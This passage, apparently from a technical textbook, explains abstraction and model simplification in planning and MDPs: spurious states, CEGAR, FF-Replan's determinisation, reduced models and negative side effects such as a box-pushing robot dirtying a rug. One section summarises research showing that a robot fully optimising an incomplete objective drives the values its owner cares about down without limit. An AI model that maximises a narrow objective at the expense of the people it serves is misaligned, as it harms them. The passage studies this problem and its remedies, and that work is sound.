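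Spurious states can make an abstraction larger than the problem it simplifies. Zilles and Holte took a blocks world with seven blocks and four table positions, which has 604,800 reachable states, and dropped the variables for what is on top of four of the blocks. An abstract action can then lift block 4 off block 5 without putting it anywhere. The resulting abstraction had 1,310,720 states, of which only 89,400 corresponded to reachable states of the original problem.

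They then removed spurious states in several ways and measured the effect on a search that uses little memory:

| Spurious states removed | Abstract states left | Average states expanded |
|---|---|---|
| By a standard automatic filter | 90,941 | 361,861 |
| By the filter and hand-written rules | 90,000 | 319,325 |
| All | 89,400 | 287,954 |

The automatic filter removed all but 1,541 of the spurious states but left the average estimate unchanged. The states it missed included the ones that created shortcuts to the goal. Removing these as well cut the search by a fifth, so the number of spurious states is a poor guide to how much they slow a planner down.

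Avoiding spurious states is hard in general. If the problem has a compact description, such as a PDDL file, deciding whether a given projection is free of them is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. Planning is also PSPACE-complete, and the proof converts the question of whether a state is reachable into one about spurious states. Checking the abstraction can therefore be as hard as solving the problem it was supposed to simplify. Deciding whether a suitable projection with a given number of variables exists is PSPACE-complete too. For abstractions that merge some of a variable's values instead of dropping the variable, the question is NP-complete even with three variables and a full list of the transitions.

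Zilles and Holte also found that an abstraction has no spurious states if it preserves every action's preconditions, a condition much like the one Srivastava and colleagues gave for the Markov property. In Rubik's Cube, a planner can ignore all the corner pieces or all the edge pieces without creating spurious states, because the way a turn moves one kind of piece never depends on the other kind. Ignoring only some of the corners is likely to create spurious states.

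An abstraction that creates no spurious states can still be a poor heuristic. In the two-disk Tower of Hanoi, ignoring the large disk creates none, since the small disk can always move. But the small disk is never more than one move from its goal, so the estimate is at most one move, while the puzzle takes three.

### Abstractions for refinement and for heuristics

ABSTRIPS used an abstract plan as a skeleton and filled in the missing steps. Bäckström and Jonsson observe that this approach once dominated planning but has largely given way to using abstractions as heuristics. Researchers usually treated the two uses as unrelated, so Bäckström and Jonsson compared what each requires of an abstraction.

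A* is guaranteed to find optimal plans only if the abstract cost between two states never exceeds the real cost. A planner that fills in the details of an abstract plan can avoid backtracking to the abstract level only if every abstract path corresponds to some real path. Bäckström and Jonsson prove that neither condition implies the other.

The truck's road map satisfies only the heuristic condition. Its estimate of 2 is below the true distance of ∞, but the truck can't carry out the two-leg plan. For the opposite case, suppose fuel is unlimited and the abstract map omits a direct road from A to C. The truck can then carry out every abstract plan as written, but the estimate of 2 is too high because the true distance is 1.

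The mismatch arises mainly because the usual conditions for refinement ignore cost. A planner may refine an abstract plan and still miss a much shorter plan, as in the pairs of switches. Admissibility does guarantee that if the real problem has a solution, so does the abstract one. When every step costs 1, an abstraction is admissible if and only if every real step has an abstract counterpart. A version of ABSTRIPS that removes a fact from the whole model meets this condition, so its abstract plans give an admissible heuristic even when the planner can't refine them.

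### Restoring fuel only at B

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), which came from model checking, combines the two uses. The program starts with a very coarse abstraction, finds an abstract plan, tests it in the full model and adds detail only where the plan fails. Seipp and Helmert (2018) use this method to build heuristics in *Counterexample-Guided Cartesian Abstraction Refinement for Classical Planning*.

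Their program starts with a single abstract state that contains everything. For the original truck, it is simpler to start from the projection onto location:

1. The program finds the cheapest abstract plan, which is to drive to B and then to C.
2. It runs this plan in the full model from (A, 1). The first leg works and leads to (B, 0). The second leg fails because it needs a unit of fuel.
3. It splits "at B" into "at B, fuel 0" and "at B, fuel 1". The states for A and C stay as they are.
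4. It works out which actions connect the new states. Every drive to B ends with an empty tank, so no action leads to "at B, fuel 1". The drive to C can start only from that state.
5. It searches again. From A, the truck can reach "at B, fuel 0" and nothing else, so there is no abstract plan.

This proves that the real problem has no plan either, because any real plan would also appear in the abstraction. The program needed only four abstract states, while a pattern database would have needed all six because it can include fuel only by tracking it in every town. Seipp and Helmert call their more flexible kind of abstraction *Cartesian*. Each abstract state lists the values it allows for each variable, and these lists can differ between abstract states.

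An abstract plan can also fail because an action leads to a different abstract state from the one in the plan, or because the plan ends without reaching the goal. The truck with a pump is an example of the first failure. After the program splits B into "no fuel" and "some fuel", the optimal abstract plan is still to drive twice, passing through "at B, some fuel". In the full model, the truck arrives at B with an empty tank. Only a truck that leaves A with two units arrives with any fuel, so the program splits A into "two units" and "less than two". The optimal abstract plan is now to refuel and drive twice, which works in the full model. The abstraction has five states, compared with nine in the full model.

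Without a time limit, the loop always ends with an optimal plan or a proof that none exists. On a large problem it usually has to stop early, but the unfinished abstraction still gives an admissible heuristic. Splitting an abstract state can raise the heuristic's estimates but never lower them.

CEGAR takes every counterexample from the full model, so it can restore a variable missing from the heuristic only if the full model contains it. If the modeller had left fuel out of the PDDL file, the plan to drive twice would pass every test, and the program would return it as a correct solution.

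### Results on competition problems

Seipp and Helmert tested the method on 1,667 problems from the optimal planning tracks of the International Planning Competitions between 1998 and 2014. Each run had 30 minutes and 2 GiB of memory, with up to 15 minutes for refinement.

| Heuristic | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| CEGAR, one abstraction | 682 |
| CEGAR, one abstraction per goal | 744 |
| CEGAR, one per landmark | 749 |
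| CEGAR, one per landmark, without repeated work | 779 |
| CEGAR, landmarks and goals combined | 790 |
| Merge-and-shrink, a more general kind of abstraction | 752 |
| iPDB, a collection of pattern databases | 860 |

A single abstraction did poorly because each further improvement in the estimate took more splits than the last. Building several abstractions of the same problem didn't help either. Ten again solved 682 problems, and a thousand solved only 515, apparently because they mostly covered the same parts of the problem.

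Dividing the problem by landmarks worked better. A landmark is a fact that must be true at some point in every plan. If the truck has enough fuel, "at B" is a landmark on the way to C. An abstraction for reaching B and another for reaching C would both include the drive from A to B. The improved version treats A and B as one place in the abstraction for C, which leaves only the drive from B to C.

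The planner then has to combine the estimates. If two abstractions both count the same two drives, their estimates add up to 4, although the real cost is 2. Seipp and Helmert avoid this by dividing each action's cost among the abstractions. They give the first abstraction only the cost required to keep its estimates unchanged, and the next one gets what is left. Here, the abstraction for B gets the cost of the first drive and the one for C gets the cost of the second, so the estimates add up to 2.

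Even the best CEGAR variant solved 70 fewer problems than iPDB, although it did better in 8 of the 40 problem domains. Seipp and Helmert report that a later version overtook iPDB. This version divides the costs in several orders and uses the highest total for each state.

CEGAR abstractions were also part of the strongest entries at the 2023 competition. *International Planning Competition 2023 Classical Tracks* (Fišer and Pommerening, 2023) lists 77 solved problems for Ragnarok, the winner of the optimal track, and 74 for Scorpion 2023, which combines Cartesian abstractions with pattern databases. Cegarplusplus, a planner named after the method, solved 65. It solved none of the Rubik's Cube problems, possibly because their actions have many conditional effects. On the other six domains, it solved one more problem than Scorpion.

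A baseline that searched without a heuristic solved 50 problems, and only ten of the 24 entries solved more. Fišer and Pommerening warn against treating the winners as the state of the art and the rest as outdated. The competition used only seven domains, so a planner's rank could depend heavily on one of them.

More recent work has looked at which counterexample to use. A problem often has many optimal abstract plans, and the original program picks one arbitrarily. *New Refinement Strategies for Cartesian Abstractions* (Speck and Seipp, 2022) shows that a more informed choice is critical and that a program can test all the optimal abstract plans at once. The 2026 programme of ICAPS, the main conference on automated planning, includes a paper by Schindler, Speck and Helmert on Cartesian abstraction refinement for simple numeric planning, where a variable such as fuel can hold any number instead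 of one of a few listed levels.

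## Leaving out unlikely outcomes when a car may get a flat tyre

The truck burned exactly one unit of fuel on every drive, so its planner could predict the result of each action. If a car instead has a 50% chance of getting a flat tyre on each drive, a fixed list of actions is no longer enough, because what the driver should do in the next town depends on whether the tyre is flat.

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s′*, and a reward function R(s, a). The solution is a policy, which assigns an action to every state. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected total reward if the agent takes action *a* now and acts optimally afterwards, and V*(s) the expected total if it also chooses the best action now:

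Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V*(s′), summed over all s′,

V*(s) = the largest Q*(s, a) over all actions *a*.

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 1 and the only reward is a 1 for arriving, V*(s) is the highest achievable probability of arriving from state s.

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, so planners often simplify an MDP before solving it. The best-known way is to leave out some outcomes.

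### Planning for one outcome and replanning after a surprise

In the probabilistic extension of PDDL, the drive looks like this:

```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (car-at ?from) (road ?from ?to) (not (flat)))
  :effect (and (car-at ?to) (not (car-at ?from))
               (probabilistic 0.5 (flat))))
```

FF-Replan (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) removes the probabilities from a planning problem and passes the result to the planner FF. It follows FF's plan until an action has an unexpected result, then plans again from the new state. Replacing uncertain actions with deterministic ones is called determinisation, and FF-Replan has two versions. The single-outcome version keeps only the most probable result of each action. The all-outcomes version turns every result into a separate action, so "drive" becomes "drive and keep the tyre" and "drive and get a flat".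 The planner can then choose which result occurs, which treats nature's choice as angelic, in the terms Srivastava and colleagues used for blocks world.

The single-outcome version won the first probabilistic planning competition in 2004. A server simulated each action and reported the new state. Each planner had up to 30 trials per problem. Yoon and colleagues later ran the all-outcomes version on the same problems. The table shows how many trials reached the goal on six of these problems.

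| Problem | Single outcome | All outcomes | Best other planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks world, where the gripper may drop a block | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Air travel, where actions rarely take effect | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Car with flat tyres, can call for help | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Car with flat tyres, no help | 7 | 7 | 30 |
| Tower of Hanoi with risky two-disk moves | 0 | 11 | 17 |
| Blocks that may explode | 3 | 5 | 0 |

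The single-outcome version failed on air travel because the most probable result of an attempt was that nothing happened. No plane ever arrived in its model, so a solvable problem looked unsolvable. The two car problems differ mainly in whether a flat tyre can be a dead end.

FF-Replan wasn't an official entry in 2006, but Yoon and colleagues ran the all-outcomes version on that year's problems too. It reached the goal in an average of 77% of trials across the nine domains, compared with 54% for FPG, the official winner.

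Little and Thiebaux (2007) objected in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning* that these benchmarks rarely put replanning at a disadvantage. They called problems that do "probabilistically interesting". The 2004 problems support their objection, since 14 of the 20 were about stacking blocks or delivering boxes, where a failed action never leads to a dead end. Yoon and colleagues largely agreed. Their planner reached the goal in 82% of trials in the 2006 tyre domain, but they found that many instances needed no careful choice of route and that on others the car seemed to have succeeded by luck.

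However, Håkan Younes, who ran the 2004 competition with Michael Littman, reports that exploding blocks world and several other domains were designed to make replanning get stuck. Putting down a block may detonate it and destroy whatever is underneath, so a careful planner first sets blocks off where they can do no damage. In Younes's worked example, even the best plan needs two placements that each fail with probability 0.3, so it succeeds with probability 0.7² = 0.49. The other planners failed all their trials on the competition problem, which suggests that methods that did reason about probabilities couldn't yet handle it either.

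### Four drives without a spare

Suppose two one-way roads lead from home to the city. The short one takes four drives and passes through three towns, none of which has a spare tyre. The long one takes six drives, and each of its five towns has a spare. A car with a flat can't drive on until somebody changes the tyre.

A flat on the last drive doesn't matter because the car has already arrived. Let V_k be the probability of arriving from a town on the short road with a working tyre and *k* drives to go. Then V_1 = 1, and every extra drive halves the chance:

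V_k = 0.5 × V_(k−1) + 0.5 × 0.

The car therefore reaches the city with probability 0.5^(n−1) on a road of *n* drives without spares, which is 1/8 for the four-drive road. The car always arrives on the long road. It needs a new tyre in half of the five towns on average, so the average journey takes 6 + 2.5 = 8.5 actions.

A determinised planner takes the short road because it requires four actions and the long road requires six. The all-outcomes version can choose "drive and keep the tyre" each time. The single-outcome version would also ignore the flat if its probability were any lower than 50%, the point at which the two outcomes are equally probable. On the short road, the car ends up in a town with a flat tyre and no spare in seven cases out of eight. FF-Replan detects the flat immediately because its state includes a variable for the tyre, and it correctly finds that no plan exists from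 there. The planner needed the possibility of a flat in its action model before the car left home.

If the single-outcome version kept the flat tyre instead, the planner would take the long road. But it would find no plan if even one town on that road had no spare, so always assuming the worst outcome doesn't work in general.

The more drives a plan has, the less likely an outcome must be before a planner can ignore it. With a 1% chance of a flat per drive, the short road succeeds 97% of the time, but a road of 100 drives without spares succeeds only 37% of the time.

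Yoon and colleagues suggest hindsight optimisation as a remedy. The program draws the outcomes of all future steps in advance, finds a plan for that known future, and records the plan's first action. After many draws, it takes the action it recorded most often. Here, seven draws in eight include a flat on one of the first three drives. Only the long road works in those draws, so the program chooses it by a wide margin. This method requires solving a separate planning problem for every draw. Yoon and colleagues tested a simpler method, policy rollout, which simulates each possible first action many times and uses FF-Replan to choose the later actions. In exploding blocks world, a prototype of policy rollout did significantly better than FF-Replan alone.

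### Using the full model only near danger

Another approach keeps the unlikely outcomes only where they matter. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) defines a reduced model as an MDP that keeps only some of each action's outcomes, with their probabilities rescaled to add to 1. Determinisation to a single outcome is the most extreme case.

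They are concerned with where the agent will be when it has to replan. In one of their examples, a robot on a pavement has a 0.1 probability of sliding into the street when moving at high speed and 0.02 at low speed. If its model leaves out sliding, the robot may have to replan while standing in traffic. They call this a negative side effect of the reduced model. They use the term only for states that the full model can reach, the reduced model leaves out, and the user has marked as unsafe for replanning, though it more often refers to harm to things outside the task.

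The proposed solution is to switch between reduced models. In the simplest version, the planner considers either an action's most probable outcome or all of its outcomes. It restores the omitted outcomes in the states that lead to an unsafe state, because restoring them in the unsafe state would be too late. The planner uses 30 small sample problems to estimate the probability of reaching an unsafe state, and considers all outcomes wherever the estimate is at least 0.25.

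Under this rule, the planner would keep the flat-tyre outcome for the first drive on the short road, which has a 0.5 probability of stranding the car. It could still ignore flats on the long road, where replanning only adds a tyre change.

The main test involved an electric car that can buy electricity from the grid and sell it back while parked. Its state records the battery charge, the time, electricity demand, the price and the announced departure time. If the owner leaves early, the car may not have enough charge. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein chose 25 representative cases from four months of charging records at an American university in 2017. They changed the parking times so that stays lasted up to eight hours and made their own assumptions about early departures, so only part of the uncertainty comes from real data. The ranges below cover four reward functions, and the side-effect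 counts are averages over 100 trials, aggregated over the 25 cases.

| Outcomes in the model | Side effects | Cost above optimal | Planning time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable one | 11.9 to 19.9 | 28% to 39% | 31% to 56% |
| Two per action | 6.6 to 12.1 | 27% to 48% | 16% to 29% |
| One or all, depending on the state | 0 | 5% to 11% | 21% to 46% |

Keeping two outcomes everywhere led to worse decisions than the mixed model under all four reward functions. It saved slightly more planning time under two of them, but less on average (about 25%, compared with 30%). On one simulated racetrack, however, the mixed model left an average of 17.0 side effects, compared with 11.6 for two outcomes per action. The mixed model also depends on the user to describe which states are unsafe. If the user doesn't mention that a town has no spare tyres, the planner may not use the full model on the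 road there. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein list finding such risks automatically as future work.

### When two states can be merged

A planner can also shrink an MDP by merging states, as the abstractions in classical planning do. Let φ(s) be the merged state that contains *s*. The strictest common criterion is bisimulation, which allows φ(s₁) = φ(s₂) only if two conditions hold for every action *a*. The rewards must be equal,

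R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a),

and so must the probability of moving into each merged state *m*,

Σ T(s′ | s₁, a) = Σ T(s′ | s₂, a), summed over all s′ in *m*.

The individual next states may differ, as long as they belong to the same merged states. For example, the three states where the car has a flat on the short road can become a single state, "stranded", because no action in any of them earns a reward or gets the car moving again.

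Merging "flat" with "not flat" in the first town breaks the second condition, because a car that tries to drive on reaches the second town with probability 1 if the tyre works and 0 if it is flat. In the third town, merging them also breaks the first condition, because only a car with a working tyre earns the reward for reaching the city.

If a modeller drops the tyre variable anyway, the merged model gives each attempt to drive on a 50% chance of success, because half of the cars that enter a town have a working tyre. In this model a driver who fails can try again, and leaves each town after two attempts on average. The short road then takes an average of 1 + 3 × 2 = 7 drives and always leads to the city, while the long one takes 1 + 5 × 2 = 11. A planner that accounts fully for these probabilities still chooses the short road, where the real car usually gets stranded. The model has lost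 the Markov property, just as the block model did without "in gripper", because in reality a second attempt after a failed one can never succeed.

### Merging states that share a best action

Bisimulation often leaves little to merge. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, compared it with four weaker criteria. They examined what each one does to planning and to Q-learning, a method that learns from experience without a model. After each step with reward *r*, Q-learning moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards

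r + γ × (the largest current estimate of Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′).

| What merged states must share | Best policy in the merged model | Q-learning on merged states |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transition probabilities | Optimal in the full model | Learns an optimal policy |
| The value of every action under every policy | Optimal | Learns an optimal policy |
| The value of every action under optimal behaviour | Optimal | Learns an optimal policy |
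| A best action and its value | Optimal | Estimates may never settle, but still point to an optimal action |
| A best action only | May be suboptimal | May settle on a suboptimal policy |

Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, show which state variables the weaker criteria can drop in a small grid world. The state consists of two coordinates, a colour and a counter. The agent can advance the colour or the counter, but neither helps it reach the goal. The counter affects no reward, so a criterion that preserves the optimal value of every action can drop it. The colour affects only the penalty for advancing the colour, which is never worth doing, so a criterion that preserves just the best action and its value can drop the colour as well. The weakest criterion also drops one of the coordinates, because the best action depends only on the other. A planner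 that uses the model produced by this last criterion finds a suboptimal policy.

Merging states can make Q-learning choose the wrong action even when the merged model can still express the optimal policy. Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, give an example with four states and two actions. In either of the two starting states, one action earns 0 and leads to a state worth 3, while the other earns 1 and leads to a state worth 1. The totals are 3 and 2, so the agent should choose the action that earns 0. The two later states share a best action, so the weakest criterion merges them. Both starting actions now lead to the same merged state, with some value *v*, so Q-learning compares 0 + *v* with 1 + *v* and chooses the wrong action whatever *v* is.

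The same thing can happen on the two roads. In the first town on either road, a car with a working tyre should drive on, so the criterion allows merging the two states, although the chance of arriving is 1/4 on the short road and 1 on the other. It even allows merging "stranded" with "flat, spare available", because all actions are equally useless to a stranded car and changing the tyre therefore counts as one of its best. After both mergers, the first drive leads to the same merged states on either road, so a learner would prefer the short road if its toll were even slightly lower.

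Jong and Stone also warn against testing variables one at a time. Suppose the state records a flat tyre twice, with a pressure sensor and a warning light. Each variable is irrelevant while the other remains, but dropping both removes the information.

Their own method looks for variables that don't affect the best action, and limits the damage from an unsafe merger by putting each merger inside an *option*. An option is a small policy that the agent can choose like any other action, and here it ignores certain variables while it runs. If ignoring them leads to poor results, the agent learns not to choose that option. They tried the method on a simulated taxi with 500 states (25 squares, five passenger locations and four destinations). For a passenger waiting in one corner, the tests correctly showed that the destination makes no difference before the pickup. Once the passenger is in the taxi,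 the destination matters everywhere except in four squares where driving north is always one of the best actions.

### How much an approximate merger can cost

In practice, two states rarely have exactly the same values. Dearden and Boutilier, in *Abstraction and Approximate Decision Theoretic Planning*, adapted Knoblock's method of building abstractions to MDPs and dropped variables with little effect on the value of a policy. The agent can carry out the abstract policy without refining it, so they needed a limit on how far it could fall short of the optimum. Their basic method keeps any variable that can influence the probability of a relevant one, so it keeps the flat tyre. They also describe a version that ignores unlikely effects, but they found it hard to build such abstractions with tight, predictable limits on the loss.

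Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, derive bounds for four kinds of approximate merging. One kind merges states if their Q* values differ by at most ε for every action. The policy from the merged model then loses at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

compared with the optimal policy, from any starting state.

The proof first bounds Δ, the largest error in the merged model's Q values. Averaging over the merged states adds an error of at most ε, and errors in the values of the next states add at most γΔ. So Δ ≤ ε + γΔ, which gives Δ ≤ ε / (1 − γ). The proof then bounds the loss from using these Q values to choose actions. The planner may overrate a bad action by Δ and underrate the best one by Δ, so each decision can lose up to 2Δ. Adding up these losses over all future steps, with the discount, gives at most 2Δ / (1 − γ).

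The bound is useful only for very small differences. With γ = 0.9, it is 200ε. If the only reward is 1 for arriving, no policy can lose more than 1, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.005. Between having a working tyre and a flat one in the last town of the short road, ε is 1.

A learner faces a further problem because it must estimate the merged model from experience. Starre's (2025) Delft dissertation discusses the difficulties of combining state abstraction with model-based reinforcement learning. Standard guarantees assume that repeated samples of an action are independent. In a merged state they may not be, since a car that failed to leave a town once will fail again. Proofs of learning guarantees can avoid this assumption by using inequalities for martingales, which are random processes whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals the current one. But even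 a learner that estimates the merged model accurately can't tell whether its own car has a flat tyre.

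## A box-pushing robot and the rug missing from its model

A driver whose model leaves out flat tyres discovers the omission when the car stops moving. If the missing variable doesn't affect the task, no such failure reveals it. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes a robot that must push a box across a room as quickly as possible. Its model covers everything that affects the time, but its designers did not consider rugs. A rug lies on the shortest route, so the robot pushes the box over it and leaves it dirty. The plan still meets every condition in the model, as it did in the example of the coffee on Sam's papers.

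Dirtying the rug is a negative side effect in the usual sense, an undesired effect that is missing from the agent's model of its actions. A side effect is avoidable if some policy completes the task without any chance of causing it. If the rug covers the whole floor, dirtying it is unavoidable.

Designers usually discover such effects late. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes some real cases. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and smeared them around the house as it continued cleaning. Another, in South Korea, caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, a problem that emerged only once people in Asia were using the product. In Boston, self-driving cars stopped for seagulls standing in the road. The cars' objective of not hitting obstacles was fine, but their model didn't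 include the fact that edging forward startles birds. Engineers later added this fact to the model.

### A missing penalty and a missing variable

The rug can be missing from the model in two ways, and each needs a different repair. Suppose the direct route is 8 pushes long, with two of them over the rug, and the route around the rug is 12 pushes long. Each push takes 1 unit of time.

In the milder case, the state records the surface under the box but the reward counts only time, so correcting the reward is enough. With a penalty of 5 for each push over the rug, the direct route's total rises to 8 + 2 × 5 = 18, and the robot takes the other route, whose total is 12. If somebody rolls up the rug, the surface variable changes and the robot goes back to the direct route.

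In the other case, the state records only the robot's position and whether it is pushing the box. The model then merges these two concrete states:

| Concrete state | Position | Pushing the box | Surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (4, 2) | yes | rug |
| x₂ | (4, 2) | yes | bare floor |

Since f(x₁) = f(x₂), any reward defined on the abstract states satisfies

R(f(x₁), push) = R(f(x₂), push).

Any penalty for the harmful push applies equally to the harmless one. Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest using the expected penalty for a state that stands for several real ones. If the rug is down with probability *q*, this is 5*q* per push, and the direct route has an expected cost of 8 + 10*q*. The robot takes the detour only if *q* is greater than 0.4. With *q* = 0.5, it takes the detour every day, even when there is no rug, and with *q* = 0.25, it dirties the rug whenever the rug is there. To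 take the detour only when the rug is down, the robot needs a new state variable that records whether the rug is there.

This argument holds only if the rug can move. If the rug always lies in the same place, the robot's position determines whether it is on the rug, and a penalty for pushing the box at (4, 2) works. But that penalty is useless in another room, and it becomes wrong when the owner moves the rug.

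Leaving out the rug was acceptable by the standards of the task. The rug doesn't slow the box, so x₁ and x₂ have the same rewards and transitions, and a planner can merge them under bisimulation. Merging them violates bisimulation only after somebody adds the rug to the reward. A program that simplifies models automatically would therefore drop the rug for the same reason the designer did.

It also matters which fact about the rug the model includes. A penalty for pushing the box over the rug requires only a variable for the surface under the box, the condition that leads to damage. A goal like "the rug is clean at the end" requires a variable for whether the rug is dirty, and an action model in which pushing the box over it makes the rug dirty.

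### How much an incomplete objective can cost

The rug's owner has to pay for cleaning, which is a limited loss. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when an incomplete objective can cause an unlimited one. In the paper's model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, but the robot's objective includes only J of them, where J < L. The person's utility U increases with every attribute. The attributes share limited resources, so a state *s* is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also increases with every attribute. Once the resources are used up, more of one attribute means less of another.

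For a simple illustration, suppose a robot has ten hours a day to divide between moving boxes (x₁) and cleaning floors (x₂). Its owner values both:

U = ln x₁ + ln x₂, with x₁ + x₂ = 10.

The robot's objective is ln x₁ alone.

| Hours moving boxes | Hours cleaning floors | Robot's objective | Owner's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.69 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
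| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 2.30 | −2.30 |

The robot's efforts help its owner until the even split. After that, each further gain in the objective lowers the owner's utility by more than the last. Going from 9.9 to 9.99 hours adds only 0.01 to the objective but lowers the owner's utility by 2.29. As x₂ approaches zero, the utility falls without limit, although the objective never exceeds ln 10, or about 2.30.

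Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two theorems about this pattern. The first is that if the optimisation converges to a state, every attribute the objective omits has its lowest possible value in that state. If an omitted attribute were any higher, the robot could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute the objective includes, and score higher on its objective.

The second theorem gives the conditions for unbounded loss. For every utility level *u*, the set of feasible states with utility of at least *u* must be compact (closed and bounded). Roughly, a large enough change in any direction must be either impossible or bad. An omitted attribute must also be able to fall low enough. Then fully optimising any continuous objective that rises with its J attributes eventually brings the person's utility down to *u* or below, however low *u* is. The ten-hour example meets these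 conditions with ln x₁ and ln x₂ as the attributes. Logarithms are used because the theorem requires attributes that can take any real value.

The result depends on the theorem's assumptions. If U is x₁ + x₂, every split of the ten hours gives a utility of 10, so neglecting the floors does no harm. The compactness condition fails in this case because the owner would accept trading one attribute for the other without limit. If the robot has to spend at least one hour on the floors, the utility never falls below 2.20. The rug has a similar lower limit, since a completely dirty rug can't get any dirtier. And if clean floors made boxes easier to move, a robot optimising only for boxes would keep the floors clean. The theorem excludes that possibility by assuming that every attribute uses up resources.

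The loss is also limited in their own illustration, a system that recommends content. Its four attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a utility of 20. A system that maximises only the sum of revenue and engagement raises these to about 7.1 each and lets the other two fall to zero, for a utility of 14.1.

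One reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference where the work appeared, wrote that the result depends heavily on the assumptions of strict increase and that readers could easily miss this. Another rejected the set-up because engineers build real systems for narrow tasks and test the objective before using it. Both points limit what the theorem can predict about a particular robot. It more convincingly explains why better optimisation of an incomplete objective can produce worse results, as in this example, where a clumsy robot that stopped at an even split would have served its owner well.

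Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse two remedies. One forbids the robot from changing any attribute that its objective omits, so any gain in the objective is a gain for the person. A reviewer objected that the world changes by itself. If the omitted attribute is the height of a growing tree, the robot has to keep cutting the tree to hold its height constant.

The other remedy is for the person to update the objective regularly, always naming the attributes that currently matter most. They measure this by an attribute's sensitivity, the utility gained per unit of resource:

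(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ).

In the ten-hour example, the sensitivity of each attribute is 1 divided by its hours. At (2, 8), the sensitivities are 0.5 for boxes and 0.125 for floors, so the owner tells the robot to work on boxes. At (5, 5), they are equal, and the owner switches the robot off. Updating the robot's goal this way guarantees an improvement only if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the time between updates. As the same reviewer pointed out, it also requires knowing U and C, and somebody who knew U could have given it to the robot instead.

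Their harm theorem applies whether or not the robot's state contains the neglected attribute, because it depends only on what the robot's actions do to the world. The first remedy applies only if the state contains the attribute, since a robot can't deliberately hold constant something it doesn't represent.

### Learning a penalty from people

The practical methods for avoiding side effects also differ in what the robot's model has to contain already.

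| Method | What the robot's model must contain | What people must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Learn a penalty | The condition that leads to damage, such as the surface | Judgements of the robot's actions |
| Change the environment | Only the task | Someone who can foresee the damage and rearrange the room |
| Ask which features may change | The damage itself, such as a dirty carpet | Answers about a few features |
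| Preserve what others can do | The damage and how it limits others | A list of goals that others may have |

Saisubramanian and colleagues developed the first two methods. In their penalty method, the robot keeps the original reward for its task and learns a second one for side effects. The task has priority, but the user allows a slack δ, which is how much worse the robot may do at the task to avoid damage. The robot collects feedback, trains a program to predict the penalty in situations it hasn't encountered, and plans again with both rewards.

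The algorithm finds the smallest slack that avoids all damage by solving the problem twice, first with every action available and then without the harmful ones, and subtracting the first result from the second. For the rug, this gives 12 − 8 = 4. If the rug covers the whole floor, the second problem has no solution, and the user has to choose how much damage to tolerate.

The tests used simulated rooms of 15 by 15 squares, with a penalty of 10 for pushing the box over one type of surface and 5 for another. Feedback in which a person stopped the robot and named a better action required the fewest examples, but somebody had to watch the robot constantly. Asking about randomly chosen actions also worked well and greatly reduced damage after 500 answers. Demonstrations were less reliable, even in large numbers, because they contain no information about states the demonstrator never visited.

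The team then removed the surface type from the data, so the robot had to predict the penalty only from whether it was pushing the box. The robot became worse at avoiding damage, because people approved a push in one place and rejected an identical-looking push in another. This test is harsher than omitting only the rug from the state, because the learner also lacked the robot's position, which would have let it memorise where a fixed rug lay.

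*Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Aishwarya Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023) found a different weakness in the older method, which limits how much slack the robot can use in each state. The paper gave the robot the option of wrapping the box in a protective sheet, at a cost of 5. In each state, the older method allows only actions that lose at most (1 − γ)δ compared with the best one, where γ is the discount factor. With a total slack of δ = 5 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 0.05, so the robot may never wrap the box, even though the total slack would cover the cost exactly.

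In 10,000 simulated runs in a larger room, the older method dirtied the rug about 97% of the time, even with a perfect model of the penalty. A robot that ignored the rug dirtied it just as often. A new method, which limits only the total loss, found no solution with a slack of 15% of the task's cost, but with 20% or more it never dirtied the rug.

The new method also handles damage that depends on the robot's whole journey. In another test, dirtying up to a quarter of the rug counted as mild damage and dirtying more as severe. The state recorded the current surface but not how much of the rug was already dirty, so the severity was not Markovian. Aishwarya Srivastava and colleagues trained a finite state controller, a small machine that moves between a fixed number of nodes as it reads the robot's actions. After training on 75 journeys, a controller with eight nodes correctly classified the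 damage in 91% of 305 new ones. The planner then adds the controller's current node to the state, which restores the missing information about the past. With a slack of 20% or more, the robot again avoided all damage.

The controller receives the journey as a set of high-level features that the designer has to provide. It can learn to track how much rug the box has crossed, but only if those features include rugs.

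### Covering the rug

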